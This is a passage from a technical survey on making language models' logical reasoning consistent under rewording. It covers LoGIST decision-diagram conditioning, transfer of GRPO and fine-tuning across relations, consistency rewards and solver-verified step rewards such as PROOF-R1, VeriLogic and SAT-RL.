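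SIP-BART handled new mixtures of problems, but all of them had the same rigid format, so the experiment doesn't test rewording. It is also only partly a neural reasoner, because a symbolic program keeps track of what has already been proved.

### Giving the model a decision diagram

Liu and colleagues designed LoGIST specifically to deal with rewording. It gives the language model an extra input that should be the same for all equivalent versions of a problem:

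1. *Build the diagram.* A program turns the premises into a decision diagram whose first question is about the statement in the query.
2. *Encode it.* A small network passes information down the diagram, treating "yes" and "no" branches differently, and produces an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the whole diagram.
3. *Train the encoder.* Diagrams with the same shape should get similar embeddings, while diagrams of similar size but different shape should get different ones. This is called contrastive learning.
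4. *Align the embedding.* Another small network converts it into a form close to the language model's own representations of text.
5. *Condition the language model.* At several layers, the model can draw on the embedding through attention. A learned gate, nearly closed at first, controls how much influence the embedding has.

The additions make the model about 3% larger and 2% slower.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,500 problems with plain "if … then" rules, then tested it on rewritten rules of kinds it had not trained on. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, and two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, in which it writes its own solutions and gets a reward for a correct final answer. These are the results on the mixed rewrites:

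| Training | Answers changed by rewriting: without → with LoGIST | Accuracy on rewritten problems: without → with LoGIST |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 19.0% → 15.8% | 63.5% → 65.1% |
| PPO | 30.6% → 13.9% | 61.8% → 64.2% |
| GRPO | 37.1% → 16.6% | 62.7% → 66.8% |

LoGIST thus helped with new kinds of edit, but it improved consistency much more than accuracy. Some of the extra consistency comes from repeating the same mistake. With PPO alone, accuracy averaged 66.4% over the original and rewritten problems. The model's two answers matched in 69.4% of pairs, so at most 30.6% of pairs had exactly one right answer, and the model got both right in at least 66.4 − 30.6/2 = 51.1%. Matching mistakes therefore made up at most 69.4 − 51.1 = 18.3% of pairs. With LoGIST, 86.1% of answers matched, but the model got both right in at most 64.2% of pairs, so at least 21.9% were matching mistakes. The share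 of pairs with both answers right probably rose too, from between 51.1% and 61.8% to between 60.6% and 64.2%.

### The diagram already contains the answer

In the earlier example about film preservation, Aurora studies cinema and does not collect discs. With a query about whether she helps preserve films, the problem's diagram looks like this:

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does Aurora help preserve films? | False | Ask about film history |
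| Does she know film history? | False | Ask about discs |
| Does she collect discs? | Ask about cinema | False |
| Does she study cinema? | False | True |

The diagram ends in "True" only when all the premises hold. According to the first row, they cannot all hold unless Aurora helps preserve films, so the query follows. The same test works whenever the query is a single statement that comes first in the order. If its "no" branch leads straight to "False", the query follows, and if its "yes" branch does, its negation follows.

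Building the diagram therefore completes the deduction, and a few lines of code could read off the answer. Some of LoGIST's gains may come from hints about the answer, not from better recognition of equivalent rules. If so, the language model uses those hints poorly. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with the whole diagram written out in the prompt, it scored 63.9% on the mixed rewrites, versus 63.5% without it, and its answers changed slightly more often.

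### When the diagram is wrong

At run time, LoGIST needs the premises and query as formulas. The dataset supplied these in the main experiments, but Liu and colleagues also tried having the original Llama model translate the text. On the mixed rewrites, 15.3% of its translations matched the reference formulas exactly and 73.6% had the right structure. Most mismatches came from different names. With these translations, accuracy with GRPO fell only from 66.8% to 65.6%, still above the 62.7% without LoGIST.

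A bad translation does less harm here than in LINC, because LoGIST's language model still receives the original text, while LINC's prover receives only the formulas. But two wordings are certain to share a diagram only if they translate into equivalent formulas, so a faulty translator can bring back the sensitivity to wording. Liu and colleagues report accuracy with the translated formulas, but not how often answers changed.

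A solver might also get more correct answers from the same translations. If "the right structure" means that only the names differed, and each translation used its names consistently, a solver would have answered at least 73.6% of the problems correctly.

### Training on other relations

Jiang and Zhai tested whether training on some relations carries over to others. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on versions of their line-of-people task with relations such as seniority and order of arrival, and kept "in front of" and "behind" for testing.

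Models given supervised fine-tuning on six relations scored perfectly on those relations, but the training hardly transferred to others. On "in front of" and "behind", which were not among the six, the fine-tuned models gave matching answers to between 56.6% and 58.3% of reworded pairs, compared with 57.3% before training. Training one of the models on both versions of each problem, with a penalty for treating them differently, made little difference.

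GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely, worked much better. Jiang and Zhai trained the model on 19 relations, none of which described positions in a line. They then tested it on "in front of" and "behind" and on a group of 12 unseen relations.

| | Accuracy, front/behind | Same answer to both, front/behind | Accuracy, 12 unseen relations | Same answer to both, 12 unseen relations |
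|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 57.3% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| After GRPO | 81.2% | 73.3% | 87.6% | 83.5% |

The accuracies are for the first version of each problem. These results come from the better of two runs. In the other run, the model gave the same answer to 67.3% of front/behind pairs and 81.3% of pairs with the 12 unseen relations. The experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better in general, because the two methods used different data and different amounts of training.

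Only 28 of the 600 training steps in the better run changed the model, because on the other steps the sampled answers to each prompt were all correct or all incorrect. The untrained model answered "yes" to over 90% of front/behind questions about lines of up to 32 people, yet a simple classifier could recover the correct answer from its internal activity almost perfectly. GRPO may mainly have taught the model to use information it already had, since 28 updates were probably too few to teach it ordering from scratch.

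The improvement had limits. GRPO trained the model on lines of 16 to 128 people. On lines of 256 or more, its answers to front/behind pairs matched less often than expected by chance. The model also still failed with the invented words "vorpward" and "morpward". Training raised the rate at which it gave the same answer from 64.8% to 93.7% for exact repeats, and from 57.3% to 73.3% for reworded pairs. Its answers became much less random, but the gap between repeats and rewordings grew from 7.5 points to 20.4.

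Training can teach a model to rely on a cue that rewording leaves in place, as happened with an earlier fine-tuned model. The prompts listed everyone's name before the premises, and by mistake the names were in the same order as the people in line. The model scored at least 99% on lines of up to 2,048 people and gave matching answers to 99.9% of pairs. When Jiang and Zhai shuffled the names, its accuracy fell to 62.3% on the first version in each pair and 66.1% on the second.

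### Rewarding agreement

Jiang and Zhai intended to reward agreement as well as correctness, with a bonus for giving the same answer to different versions of a problem. The bonus had no effect. GRPO compares the four answers to a single prompt and rescales the differences between their rewards. The correct answers all had one reward and the wrong answers all had a lower one, so the bonus changed only the gap between the two, and the rescaling canceled that change.

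They then grouped the answers to all four versions of a problem so that the bonus could work. The bonus raised agreement on the 12 unseen relations by 1.8 points in one run and 0.2 in another, while changing only the random seed moved agreement by 1.3 to 2.8 points. The answer most samples gave was almost always correct, so rewarding agreement added little to rewarding correctness.

*CC-LEARN* (Ye, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly small effect on questions that require general knowledge. The researchers grouped questions that share a reasoning pattern but differ in subject, such as whether two films are both documentaries about a certain country. The model wrote one short program to answer all six questions in a group. One version of the training rewarded every correct answer, and the other gave that reward only if at least four of the six answers were correct.

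On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the share of groups with at least five correct answers rose from 13.6% to 20.8% with the ordinary reward and to 22.0% with the group reward. Across five datasets, the difference between the two rewards ranged from −0.6 to +1.2 points, well within the margins of error.

A reward for agreement alone has a more basic problem, because a model can earn it by always answering "yes". *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026), which covers reasoning about both images and text, avoids this by giving the bonus only when the model answers both versions correctly.

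### Rewarding valid steps

Rewarding only the final answer also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to check the reasoning. In its method, PROOF-R1, the model must state the premises, rule and conclusion of each step. If an SMT solver confirms that the premises entail the conclusion, later steps may build on it. Credit for a correct final answer goes only to the steps that the answer depends on.

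Training used ProverQA, and testing also included two datasets outside the training data. "Verified" is how often the model's reasoning passed all the logical checks.

| Test | Measure | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | PROOF-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Accuracy | 88.9% | 85.6% | 90.9% |
| FOLIO | Verified | 38.9% | 41.0% | 59.7% |
| ProofWriter | Accuracy | 80.9% | 82.2% | 94.9% |
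| ProofWriter | Verified | 51.8% | 41.0% | 85.5% |

As in Jiang and Zhai's experiment, reinforcement learning transferred better than supervised fine-tuning. But these are new problems rather than edited versions of the same one, so the results don't show whether rewording a problem would change the model's answer. The premises of each problem were also written as formulas, so the model didn't have to translate them.

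*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model argue separately that the query is true, that it is false and that the premises leave it open. Lean checks the proofs in the first two arguments, and each argument gets its own reward. On six logic benchmarks, average gains over the strongest earlier methods ranged from 1.83% for Qwen3-8B to 6.39% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. The reward's consistency term compares the final answer with the arguments in the same response, not with the answer to a reworded problem.

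Training can also teach a model to use a solver. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a model to work with solvers such as Z3 over several turns, and report substantial gains on logic tasks both similar to and different from the training tasks. This kind of training could improve translation, the weak point of translate-then-solve systems. To test whether it makes these systems robust, researchers would have to give the trained model equivalent texts and check whether it writes equivalent formulas.
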